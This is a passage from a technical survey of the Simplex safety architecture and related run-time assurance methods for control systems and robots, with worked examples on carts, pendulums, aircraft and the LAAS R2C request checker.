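Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe how the three parts can share one processor. With a switching rule that looks one step ahead, a cycle works as follows:

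1. The safety controller reads the sensors and places its command in the actuator's buffer.
2. The advanced controller computes its own command.
3. The switching logic predicts the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, and the machine would break no safety rule on the way there, the advanced controller's command replaces the one in the buffer. Otherwise, the safety controller's command remains.

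The order is important because the safe command is already waiting if the advanced controller crashes or takes too long.

Every accepted command therefore leads to another recoverable state, and after a refusal the safety controller takes over from one.

The fallback can be simpler than a controller. For a hospital pump that gives morphine on request, the Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) suggests a limit based on the patient's weight and the amount of morphine allowed over a given period. If the patient asks for too much, the pump stops the drug and alerts the nurses. For a machine that has to keep moving, finding the states it can recover from takes more mathematics.

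### Deriving the recoverable region

The standard derivation starts with a *linear* model of the machine,

ẋ = Ax + Bu.

Here x contains the state variables, such as position and speed, ẋ is their rate of change, and u is the command. The matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how it responds to commands. The safety controller multiplies the state by a fixed set of gains K to get the command u = Kx, so the machine then follows ẋ = (A + BK)x.

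The next step is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the machine's distance from its target state that shrinks under the safety controller. For a linear machine it can have the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x.

If V decreases over time at every state except the target, the machine cannot leave the ellipsoid of states with V ≤ 1, because leaving would require V to rise.

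This proves that the machine will settle at its target, but it could still break a safety rule on the way. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the general point that stability is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The whole ellipsoid must therefore fit inside the constraint set. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, write each safety rule as aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, where aᵢ is a list of known numbers. With Q = P⁻¹, the ellipsoid satisfies the rule exactly when

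aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1.

The safety controller's commands must also stay within the actuator's limit. For a machine with a single control input, this requires KQKᵀ ≤ u_max², where u_max is that limit.

Many ellipsoids may satisfy these conditions. Engineers want the largest, because a larger one gives the advanced controller more freedom. The volume is proportional to √det Q, so a computer can search for the gains K and the matrix Q that maximise it. The difficulty is that the conditions contain the product of these two unknowns. Writing Y = KQ removes the product, and the condition that V always falls becomes

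AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. This is a *linear matrix inequality*, a condition on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The safety rules and actuator limits can take the same form. Such problems are convex, so a solver does not get stuck on an ellipsoid that is only better than its neighbours. The gains are then K = YQ⁻¹.

All of this work happens before operation. While the machine runs, the switching logic only has to predict the next state and calculate xᵀPx, which takes about twenty multiplications for a machine with four state variables.

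### An accepted and a refused command

For example, a cart might run on a rail 2 metres long. Its state is its position p, measured from the middle, and its velocity v. The cart must stay within 1 metre of the middle and keep its speed below 1 metre per second. Its motor can accelerate it at up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction.

Let the safety controller command u = −p − v, which pulls the cart toward the middle and damps its motion. Choose V = p² + v². Since ṗ = v and v̇ = u,

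dV/dt = 2pv + 2v(−p − v) = −2v².

V never increases, so a cart that starts inside the circle p² + v² ≤ 1 stays there. The circle lies within the limits on position and speed, and the safety controller's commands never exceed √2 (about 1.41) while the cart is inside it. No larger ellipse centred on the target fits within the limits.

This example assumes that the safety controller adjusts its command continuously. V momentarily stops changing whenever the cart is at rest, which leaves no margin for a controller that updates its command in steps. The strict inequality in the general derivation provides some margin.

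Now suppose the cart is at 0.9 metres and moving toward the end of the rail at 0.4 metres per second. V is 0.97, so the state is recoverable. The advanced controller sends a command u that will apply for 0.1 seconds, and the switching logic predicts

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005u and v′ = v + 0.1u.

| Command | Predicted position | Predicted speed | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, u = −1 | 0.935 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.96 | Accept |
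| Keep the same speed, u = 0 | 0.940 m | 0.4 m/s | 1.04 | Refuse |
| Accelerate, u = 1 | 0.945 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.14 | Refuse |

None of the predicted states breaks a safety rule, but after accelerating, the cart would need 8.3 centimetres to stop even with full braking and would have only 5.5. The switching logic therefore rejects the command while the safety controller can still stop the cart. The safety controller commands −1.3, and the cart stops about 3 centimetres before the end and returns toward the middle.

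Keeping the same speed is a closer case. Full braking from the predicted state would stop the cart at 0.993 metres, but the safety controller brakes less hard, so the cart would reach 1.005 metres before turning back. The state is in the safe set, but this safety controller cannot keep the cart within bounds from there. The circle covers 83% of the safe set's area, and the advanced controller cannot use the rest.

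*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common alternative that shrinks the recoverable region by a margin and checks only the present state. The margin must cover the farthest the state can move before the next check. For the cart this is about 0.18, so the circle's radius falls from 1 to 0.82 and its area falls by a third. The safety controller would already be driving the cart in the example, even if the advanced controller was about to brake.

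To keep the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the boundary, Nesti and colleagues returned control of their pendulum to the neural network only once the state entered a much smaller inner region, whose size they chose by experiment. Staying inside the outer region does not guarantee that the state will reach the inner one quickly. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods for designing backup controllers because they set no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course.

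### When the ellipsoid no longer fits the machine

Most machines are only approximately linear. Wang and colleagues' linear model of a pendulum balanced on a cart is accurate only when the pendulum is nearly upright, so they suggest limiting the angle to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, and the angular speed to 0.1 radians per second. The pendulum may be recoverable beyond these limits, but the linear proof does not cover those states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise notes that fixed ellipsoids take little computation to check but are too cautious for nonlinear systems.

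Damage can cause the opposite error, in which the ellipsoid includes states that are no longer recoverable. If a wheel on the pendulum's cart is damaged, friction increases and the cart responds differently to the same command. The safety controller's software may still work, but its proof applies to the undamaged cart. Wang and colleagues add a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model, and the system switches to a more robust safety controller when the estimate passes a threshold. Their method needs known bounds on the effects of the damage and assumes that the sensors and actuators still work.

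Some plants have no precise model. Foo's slides on Sha's work give chemical process control as an example and say that engineers may have to establish the recovery region by experiment, which would leave it without a proof.

### Sha's reliability argument

Simplex costs extra money because engineers have to build two controllers when one might be enough. In 2001, Sha asked whether that money would be better spent on several different versions of the complex program or on one version built as well as possible.

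The main rival was *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority's output. Unlike identical copies, these programs may have different bugs. Sha's comparison rests on three postulates. Complex software has more bugs, the last bugs are harder to remove than the first, and every project has a limited budget. A formula that fits them is

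R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Complexity here means the number of cases that engineers must check, so a slow program can still be simple. Three teams must share the budget, which leaves each with E/3.

If kCt = 1 for the full program, a single version built with an effort of 10 has a reliability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. Dividing that effort equally among three versions gives each a reliability of r = e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. If they fail independently, at least two will work with probability 3r² − 2r³, or 83.3%, so a majority vote among the three is less reliable than the single version.

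The table extends the comparison to a larger budget and two other designs. The first is a *recovery block*, which tries the versions in turn until an output passes a check. The second follows Sha's approach and puts half the effort into a safety controller and switching logic, which together are assumed, for illustration, to have a tenth of the full program's complexity.

| Design | Reliability with effort 10 | Reliability with effort 100 |
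|---|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Three versions with a majority vote | 83.3% | 99.7% |
| Three versions tried in turn, with a perfect check | 98.3% | 99.997% |
| Simple safety controller and switching logic | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The last row gives only the probability that the safety part works. The advanced controller may fail more often, but those failures reduce performance without compromising safety.

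According to the formula, three independent versions do better than one once a single version would be more than about 95.6% reliable. The conclusion in Foo's slides that a single version beats three "nearly all the time" therefore holds only for programs below that level, and safety-critical software usually has to be far above it.

The stronger objection to N-version programming is that, according to the slides, no method can ensure that different versions have independent faults. Teams working from the same specification may all misread the same sentence. If a total effort of 100 is split among three versions, each fails about 3% of the time. If a little under 30% of those failures affect all three versions together, voting is no more reliable than a single version built with the full effort.

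The recovery block has the best figures with either budget, but its formula assumes a perfect check that takes no effort to build. Sha's sorting example nearly meets that assumption. A steering command is much harder to check, so Simplex instead checks whether the safety controller can still recover the system. The effort of building that check belongs in the budget for the safety part.

Sha's approach depends on the safety part being much simpler than the whole. If it had half the complexity and half the effort, it would be only as reliable as a single version. The advantage in the table comes entirely from assuming that a tenth of the complexity is enough. That assumption is plausible for a controller that only has to return a machine to a safe state, but less so if the fallback has to land an aircraft.

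The model shows how these choices affect one another, but it does not predict real failure rates. Nobody has a measured value of k for a new project, and software bugs appear when the input that triggers them arrives, not at random times. The Software Engineering Institute's history cites Sha's paper for the claim that Simplex significantly outperforms N-version programming under a wide range of conditions, but that claim depends on the model's assumptions.

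### From pendulums to aircraft

The first demonstrations used an inverted pendulum, which falls quickly if its controller fails. Sha and colleagues invited audience members to change the control software while the pendulum was balancing and insert any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In a second demonstration with three computers, even a malicious user with full privileges on one of them could not degrade the control. Sha's group later put a pendulum online, where anyone could submit a controller and watch the system take back control if the submitted controller performed badly.

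A pendulum is a good test of the switching, but its dynamics are simple and well known. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied Simplex to semiconductor production, which was closer to its original purpose. They used it to control plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, which lays thin films on wafers using an electrically charged gas. The main concern there may be lost production rather than injury, and Simplex lets engineers try a better controller without halting the line.

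Abdi and colleagues report that engineers have used linear matrix inequalities to design Simplex systems for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter. The Software Engineering Institute's history lists three prototypes: the pendulum, a Navy-funded diving control system and a study of advanced F-16 manoeuvres. The F-16 study used Lockheed Martin's simulator, so it provides no evidence from flight. The history also lists the F-22 and F-35 as notable applications of Simplex principles but gives no test results for them.

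Sha's best-known comparison is with the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. Those laws had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote about them in 2008. He counts them as simple because engineers understand them well and they have proved reliable. This standard differs from the formal proof that Simplex requires for a safety controller.

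Sha concludes that the 777 under its normal controller should fly within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise. Simplex would require the same, but Sha's conclusion does not show that the aircraft's computers check every command against an ellipsoid. The 777 is evidence that aircraft makers value a simple, mature backup, but weaker evidence that the Simplex switching rule works in service. The aircraft also has three control channels, each with three different makes of processor, to protect against hardware faults. The secondary controller protects against errors in the normal controller's software.

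Simplex can also supervise sensing. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied it to a laboratory camera system that located small cars, which had been colliding with each other. In trials, the new design reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence in each location, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

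### Protecting the safety controller from crashes and overruns

If the two controllers share a computer, a bug in the advanced controller might overwrite the safety controller's memory or occupy the processor past its deadline. The original Simplex design gives each part of the software its own protected memory. To prevent overruns, it can measure how much processor time the advanced controller uses or give the safety controller higher priority.

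Both measures depend on the operating system. If it crashes, the safety controller stops too, and Abdi and colleagues point out that the original design offers no protection against this. Verifying the whole operating system would solve the problem but would give up much of the saving in verification effort that justified Simplex.

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) move the safety controller to separate hardware instead. Their design covers faults in the operating system and the main processor as well as in the advanced controller. The safety controller runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The chip needs no operating system, so it can keep controlling the machine when the main computer crashes or freezes.

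Moving the controller to a chip can add errors, because engineers have to translate its design into circuits. Bak and colleagues therefore generate the hardware code automatically from a checked description of the architecture. They applied the method to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker, and tested it by deliberately introducing faults.

The Software Engineering Institute's history mentions a cheaper alternative to separate hardware, which places the safety controller on a secured core of a multicore chip. Abdi and colleagues keep everything on one processor and restart the whole computer after a fault. A hardware timer triggers the restart unless the software regularly confirms that the critical tasks have finished. The computer then reloads its software from read-only memory and runs any unfinished tasks again.

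A restart can delay a task by more than the reload time, because the interrupted task has to start over. In one of Abdi and colleagues' examples, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and must run every 3, 8 and 22 units. They meet every deadline in normal operation. If the computer restarts just before time 10, the longest task has done three of its four units of work and has to begin again. The other tasks keep interrupting it, so it is one unit short at its deadline, time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. Engineers must therefore reserve enough processor time for the critical tasks to run twice.

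## Simplex variants that check safety by computation at run time

The ellipsoid in the original Simplex design leaves out many states from which the safety controller could recover, so the switching logic overrules the advanced controller more often than necessary. Suppose the cart on the 2-metre rail is 0.9 metres left of the middle and moving back toward it at 0.6 metres per second. V is 1.17, so the state is outside the ellipsoid, but if the safety controller took over, V would fall below 1 in about 0.2 seconds and the cart would stay within its position and speed limits. Later versions of Simplex find such states by calculating at run time what the machine would do next.

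### Why a fixed region is small

*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) attributes the lost states to two features of the ellipsoid method. The method requires the safety controller to stay below the actuator's limit, although a controller that sometimes reaches the limit may still recover. An ellipsoid also fits badly into a region with corners, and the fit gets worse as the number of state variables grows. A ball fills 31% of the box around it in four dimensions and 0.25% in ten.

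Engineers could instead simulate the recovery from every point on a grid of states before operation. With 11 state variables and 100 values of each, this takes 10²² simulations. Bak and colleagues calculate that these would take 317 million years at one microsecond each. The machine's real state could still fall between two grid points.

### Real-time reachability

*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state a machine could reach from a given starting set. Bak and colleagues run it during operation. They let the advanced controller take the machine outside the ellipsoid if the calculation shows that the safety controller would bring it back inside without breaking a safety rule on the way. The calculation can stop when it reaches the ellipsoid, because the earlier proof covers what happens from then on.

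Their algorithm surrounds the possible states with a box, which has two opposite faces for each state variable:

1. For each face, a function supplied by the engineers bounds how fast the machine's motion could push it outward.
2. The program moves the faces at those speeds for a short time, until one of them could leave the area for which its bound holds.
3. It calculates new bounds and repeats the process up to the required time.
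4. If processor time remains, it halves the step size and starts again, which gives a tighter box.

Suppose the cart's position is between 0.90 and 0.92 metres and its speed stays between 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. After 0.1 seconds, its position is between 0.93 and 0.96 metres. The box grows because it pairs the farthest position with the highest speed, whether or not the cart could have both. This accumulating error, called the *wrapping effect*, makes long predictions too cautious. That is one reason to stop the calculation at the ellipsoid.

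Even a coarse box contains every reachable state, so stopping the computation any time after the first pass can cause an unnecessary refusal but not an unsafe approval.

On a model of an inverted pendulum with four state variables, the method enlarged the advanced controller's region by 227%, compared with a best possible improvement of 247% estimated from simulations. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), the journal version, describes the new region more loosely as "over twice as large". The percentages could mean either the increase or the new size relative to the old, but on both readings the method found more than 90% of the states that the simulations classed as recoverable.

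The journal version also reports tests on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, the first time this kind of calculation had run in real time on embedded hardware. Running in real time is a weaker guarantee than a proved time limit. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out that the earlier methods became more precise the longer they ran. Lübke and Schupp's method fixes the precision in advance, which bounds the number of repetitions and therefore the worst-case execution time. Their smallest bound on an Infineon microprocessor is 32.9 milliseconds, eight times the interval between commands on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum.

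*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies run-time safety checking to autonomous vehicles among obstacles and opponents. The safety controller takes over if the set of states the vehicle could reach touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. This rule detects danger within a short horizon, but it does not by itself show that the safety controller can still avoid the collision. Bak and colleagues' method does show this, because it computes the safety controller's recovery.

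### Black-Box Simplex: storing a checked way out

Real-time reachability still needs a safety controller that engineers have verified near the target state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Neither controller has to be correct, because the switching logic always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked.

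The stored sequence must be *permanently safe*. If the machine carries out its commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, it must never break a safety rule, whatever disturbances the model allows. For a car, such a sequence might steer to the roadside, brake and remain stopped. Each control cycle then works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a full sequence that should end safely.
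3. The switching logic checks the new sequence by simulation or, if the model includes uncertainty, by reachability analysis.
4. If the new sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it fails the check, or the check takes too long, the old sequence remains.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list.

The safety proof is by induction. It assumes that the stored sequence is permanently safe at the start of a cycle. The switching logic either keeps that sequence or replaces it with another permanently safe one. After the machine carries out the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state because the check covered the whole sequence, so the assumption holds in the next cycle. Engineers only have to supply an initial safe sequence, such as remaining at rest.

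The safety proof relies on the check and the model but not on either controller. A poor backup controller makes the machine fall back on stored commands more often, but does not make it unsafe. Because a switching logic that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the safety theorem, Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about *transparency*. Under this theorem, the advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe course of action available, the backup controller always finds one, and the switching logic always accepts it.

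### Tests with robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers chose accelerations by numerical optimisation, and the experimenters limited the iterations to make them produce unsafe plans. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The switching logic rejected it, and the previous plan kept the robots apart. In a harder test with 12 robots, the switching logic rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

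However, the check in this experiment has a gap. It accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance throughout and their straight-line paths afterwards never cross. Two robots on parallel paths half a unit apart can pass this test when one is five units behind the other. If the robot behind is faster, it will later overtake at that half-unit distance, which counts as a collision. No such collision happened in the reported runs, but the proof depends on the check being correct.

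The second study used simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward each other across a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of a collision avoidance system. Most analysis of that system covers encounters between two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues ran it for every pair and had no proof that it would work for a group. Here the check requires every pair to have been moving apart for several seconds by the end of the plan. This closes the gap in the robot check, because two aircraft moving apart on straight courses at constant speed will keep moving apart.

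| Aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

The required separation was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex made smaller changes to the direct routes. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

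These results do not show that the check would be fast enough in flight. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second needs 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees. Faster code or several processors could let the simulation look far enough ahead. If the check ran out of time, the aircraft would remain safe by following their stored plan, which at the start was to fly in circles.

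Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought on whether to verify the backup controller. One requires the backup controller and the switching logic to be verified. The other assumes nothing about the backup controller and relies on the most recently computed safe trajectory.

### Switching compared with the smallest safe change

A *safety filter* modifies the proposed command as little as possible instead of handing control to another controller. *Active set invariance filtering* finds the closest safe command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. The safety constraint in this problem usually comes from a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

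The *double integrator* is the standard simple example. It is a machine whose command sets its acceleration u, such as the car approaching a wall at distance d and speed v. With a strongest braking of 1 metre per second squared, its safe set is v² ≤ 2d, so a suitable barrier function is

h = 2d − v².

Its rate of change is ḣ = −2v(1 + u). The filter requires

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. This lets h shrink toward zero but never pass it. For a car moving toward the wall, the condition becomes

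u ≤ −1 + αh/(2v).

Far from the wall, the limit is high and has no effect. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the filter requires full braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so there is always a permitted command.

Suppose the planner keeps commanding the car to drive at 1 metre per second. The table compares a filter with α = 2 per second to a switching logic that brakes fully at the edge of the safe set. Both act continuously, with perfect information.

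| | Switching | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| First intervention | 0.5 m from the wall | 1 m from the wall |
| Braking | Immediately 1 m/s² | Rises gradually to about 0.74 m/s² |
| Outcome | Stops at the wall | Approaches the wall ever more slowly |

The filter brakes more smoothly than switching but intervenes earlier. If the planner had braked on its own at 0.6 metres, switching would never have interfered, but the filter would already have slowed the car. Making the smallest change at each moment therefore does not always minimise interference over the whole drive. Raising α to 10 delays the filter's first intervention to 0.6 metres but makes the braking more abrupt.

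For most machines, no simple formula describes the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can then use a known backup manoeuvre and a smaller *backup set* already known to be safe. A state passes if the manoeuvre would take the machine into the backup set without breaking a rule. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup set contains every state in which the car is stopped before the wall. Simulating the braking gives the same answer as v² ≤ 2d. Bak and colleagues' calculation has the same structure, with the ellipsoid as the backup set.

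On a machine more complicated than the car, a filter's actuator limits and several safety constraints can conflict, so that no command satisfies them all. Mehmood and colleagues note that a filter can become unsafe if its optimisation problem has no solution or the solver performs badly. Black-Box Simplex would instead carry on with its stored commands.

A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safety controller more weight near danger. This avoids sudden switches but is hard to prove safe, because the commands may cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands can steer the vehicle into the tree.

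### Chattering and handing control back

Engineers call rapid switching between commands *chattering*. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes it as a problem for filters too, because small changes in the measured state can turn a constraint on and off near the edge of the safe set. This can happen in the car example even though the filter's formula is smooth. An error of e in the measured distance changes the limit on u by αe/v. At 0.1 metres per second, a 1-centimetre error changes the limit by 0.2 metres per second squared if α is 2, but by 1 metre per second squared if α is 10, which is as large as the difference between full braking and none.

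Systems that switch between controllers usually prevent rapid switching back and forth with *hysteresis*, making the rule for returning control stricter than the rule for taking it away. For Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, xᵀPx must fall below 0.1 before control returns, which defines an inner region with 1% of the outer region's volume. Their rover relies on an operator instead. When an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the rover stops, and the operator must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. In one test, the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safety layer triggered the stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

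Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new sequence passes the check. The induction proof shows that this is safe no matter how often it happens, but it does not limit the number of switches.

Returning control to a controller that still has the same fault may only repeat the problem. *Neural Simplex*, a design for neural network controllers, retrains the network during operation. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), Neural Simplex also sends limited information from the safety controller to the network to reduce unnecessary takeovers. It still needs a safety controller that engineers have verified in advance.

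Bansal and colleagues apply a similar idea to autonomous cars. When their safety layer rejects an action, it returns the violated constraint to the planner and requests another action. It brakes only if the second action also fails the check. In simulations with an obstacle that the planner had missed, this let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. The safety theorem covers the retry because it assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action. Each retry would add risk with the imperfect statistical checks that Wan and colleagues analyse.

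### Choosing among several safety controllers

Calculating reachable sets during operation can take too long on a small processor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* therefore does the slow calculations at the design stage and keeps separate results for different situations. Its example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before operation, a program calculates a recoverable region for each range of path curvature, containing the states that are recoverable for every curvature in that range. This took about 100 minutes per safety controller on a laptop. During operation, the switching logic estimates the curvature ahead and uses the region for the matching range. That region is larger than one that had to work for every possible curvature.

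The robot has two safety controllers. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The advanced controller may act if either safety controller could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the system may change only to a faster safety controller, which limits the number of switches.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the experimenters reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot's deviation within 1 metre every time. On the physical robot, the same prediction allowed deviations of 5 to 11 metres.

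| Prediction horizon on the physical robot | Largest deviation | Within 1 metre in every configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | No |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | No |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | Yes |

The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. A longer horizon compensated by making the switching logic act earlier, but the experimenters chose its length by trial, so the original proof does not cover this correction. With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the system supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Over three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The check took an average of 0.03 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond control period.

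### Perception errors

All of these proofs start from an estimate of the machine's state and surroundings. If the car's rangefinder overestimates the distance to the wall by 10 centimetres, the switching logic brakes 10 centimetres too late and the car hits the wall at 0.45 metres per second. With the filter, it hits at about 0.34 metres per second. As with the mobile robots' position errors, engineers can restore the proof by adding the largest possible error to the required distance.

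Speed errors matter more for a stored plan, because its commands do not respond to new measurements. Mehmood and colleagues repeated their check for seven robots with errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity. Over a 3.6-second plan, the velocity error alone can shift a robot by 0.36 units. The program calculated all the possible positions in about 1.5 milliseconds, fast enough for the check to include such errors. The 12-robot test assumed exact measurements, and its margin of 0.024 units was much smaller than the position error in the seven-robot test.

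The delivery robot's switching logic also has to estimate the path's curvature to choose which recoverable region to use. It does this by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Fitting to a long stretch smooths out noise but can make a sharp bend look gentle, so the logic may approve a state from which the robot cannot recover on the real bend. Fitting to a short stretch follows the bend better but causes false alarms. The physical robot used the long stretch.

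An obstacle that the sensors miss altogether is a different kind of error, since no margin around the known obstacles will cover it. *Perception Simplex*, the design on which Bansal and colleagues build, gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. This is a conventional geometric program that uses lidar and comes with a proved detection limit. It always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

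y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Low obstacles are therefore certain to be detected only at close range. The car's maximum safe speed is the speed from which it can stop within that range. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the lidar program finds, the car brakes to a stop.

Perception Simplex cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection. The layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested each system ten times in a driving simulator with an obstacle that the neural network had missed.

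| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in an adjacent lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Using an unverified output in a safety layer normally defeats the layer's purpose. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the output is *independent* of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function feeds into the other. The guarantee covers cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues exclude any function that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault in that function could disable both the network's detector and the safety layer.

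This definition of independence is weak because lane and obstacle detection can satisfy it while using the same camera, so glare or a corrupted image may cause both to fail together. If the network misses a stopped car and misplaces the lane boundary, the safety layer may place that car in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design carries a higher risk when both functions fail, but say that neither system's guarantee covers this case. Their proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it still holds for obstacles moving away from the car.

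## The LAAS request checker

Simplex and its variants evaluate a command by the physical state it would lead to, such as a cart's position and speed. A robot that runs many programs at once also needs protection against activities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) gives examples that a certification body might ask about. A rover should not move while communicating or drilling, and a robot arm should not open its gripper while holding an object.

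LAAS, a French public research laboratory in Toulouse, built a safety layer for such combinations. Félix Ingrand and Frédéric Py published its design in 2002 under the name R2C (Requests and Resources Checker). It checks every request the planning software sends to the rest of the robot. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues class it as a *safety bag*, a component that intercepts requested actions and rejects those that break its safety rules. They trace the term to Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking system. Railways have the same problem, since a route that is safe for one train can be deadly if another train's route crosses it.

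### Where the checker sits

In *Architectures Logicielles pour la Robotique Autonome*, Ingrand divides the robot's software into three levels. The *decisional level* contains a planner, which works out a timed plan for the whole mission, and an *executive*, which breaks each task in the plan into detailed steps. The *functional level* consists of modules that sense, compute and move. Each module offers a set of services, which other programs start, adjust or interrupt by sending it requests. When a service ends, its module returns a reply reporting success, failure or interruption.

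R2C occupies the *execution control level* between these two and has to work in hard real time.

Ingrand acknowledges that the decisional and functional levels could run the robot without a checker between them. He wants one because planning software is complex enough to behave in unintended ways even when experts write it. Even a correctly built planner needs checking, because its plan is valid only relative to its model of the robot and its knowledge of the current state. A mistake in either could be fatal.

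### How valid requests become dangerous

The LAAS rover Dala, a wheeled robot made by iRobot, shows how such combinations arise. On fairly flat ground, a module called NDD steers Dala around obstacles toward a target. NDD repeatedly writes a speed command to a *poster*, a data area that other modules can read, and the wheel controller, RFLEX, reads it there. Another module, Antenna, simulates communication with an orbiting spacecraft.

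Each module already checks the parameters of an incoming request and interrupts any of its own running services that are incompatible with the requested one. But these checks don't cover other modules, so a request for NDD to drive and a request for Antenna to transmit can each pass and together put the rover in a forbidden state.

The planner might cause this if its model left out the conflict between driving and transmitting. The executive can also cause it while following a sound plan, because it has some freedom to handle failures locally. Ingrand gives the example of a robot that fails to take a picture with a faulty camera and tries again with a spare. If the spare were mounted on a pan-and-tilt unit that the rover was using to watch the ground ahead, turning the unit would leave the rover driving without that view, a combination the planner had not evaluated.

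R2C also checks requests that modules send each other without going through the decisional level, so its protection does not depend on where a request comes from.

### The checker's record of the robot

To check a combination, R2C needs a record of the services already running. It builds this record during operation from all the requests sent to the modules and all the replies they return. A request that passes adds a running service to the record, and a reply removes it. Ingrand's *LAAS architecture* expands the name as "Requests and Replies Checker". The checker also monitors resource use.

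R2C updates its record before it passes a reply to the executive. If it passed the reply first, the executive could request a transmission as soon as it received the reply that a drive had finished, and R2C could refuse because its record still showed the rover moving. A late update after a new request would be more dangerous, because requests to drive and to transmit could arrive almost together and both pass before either service was in the record.

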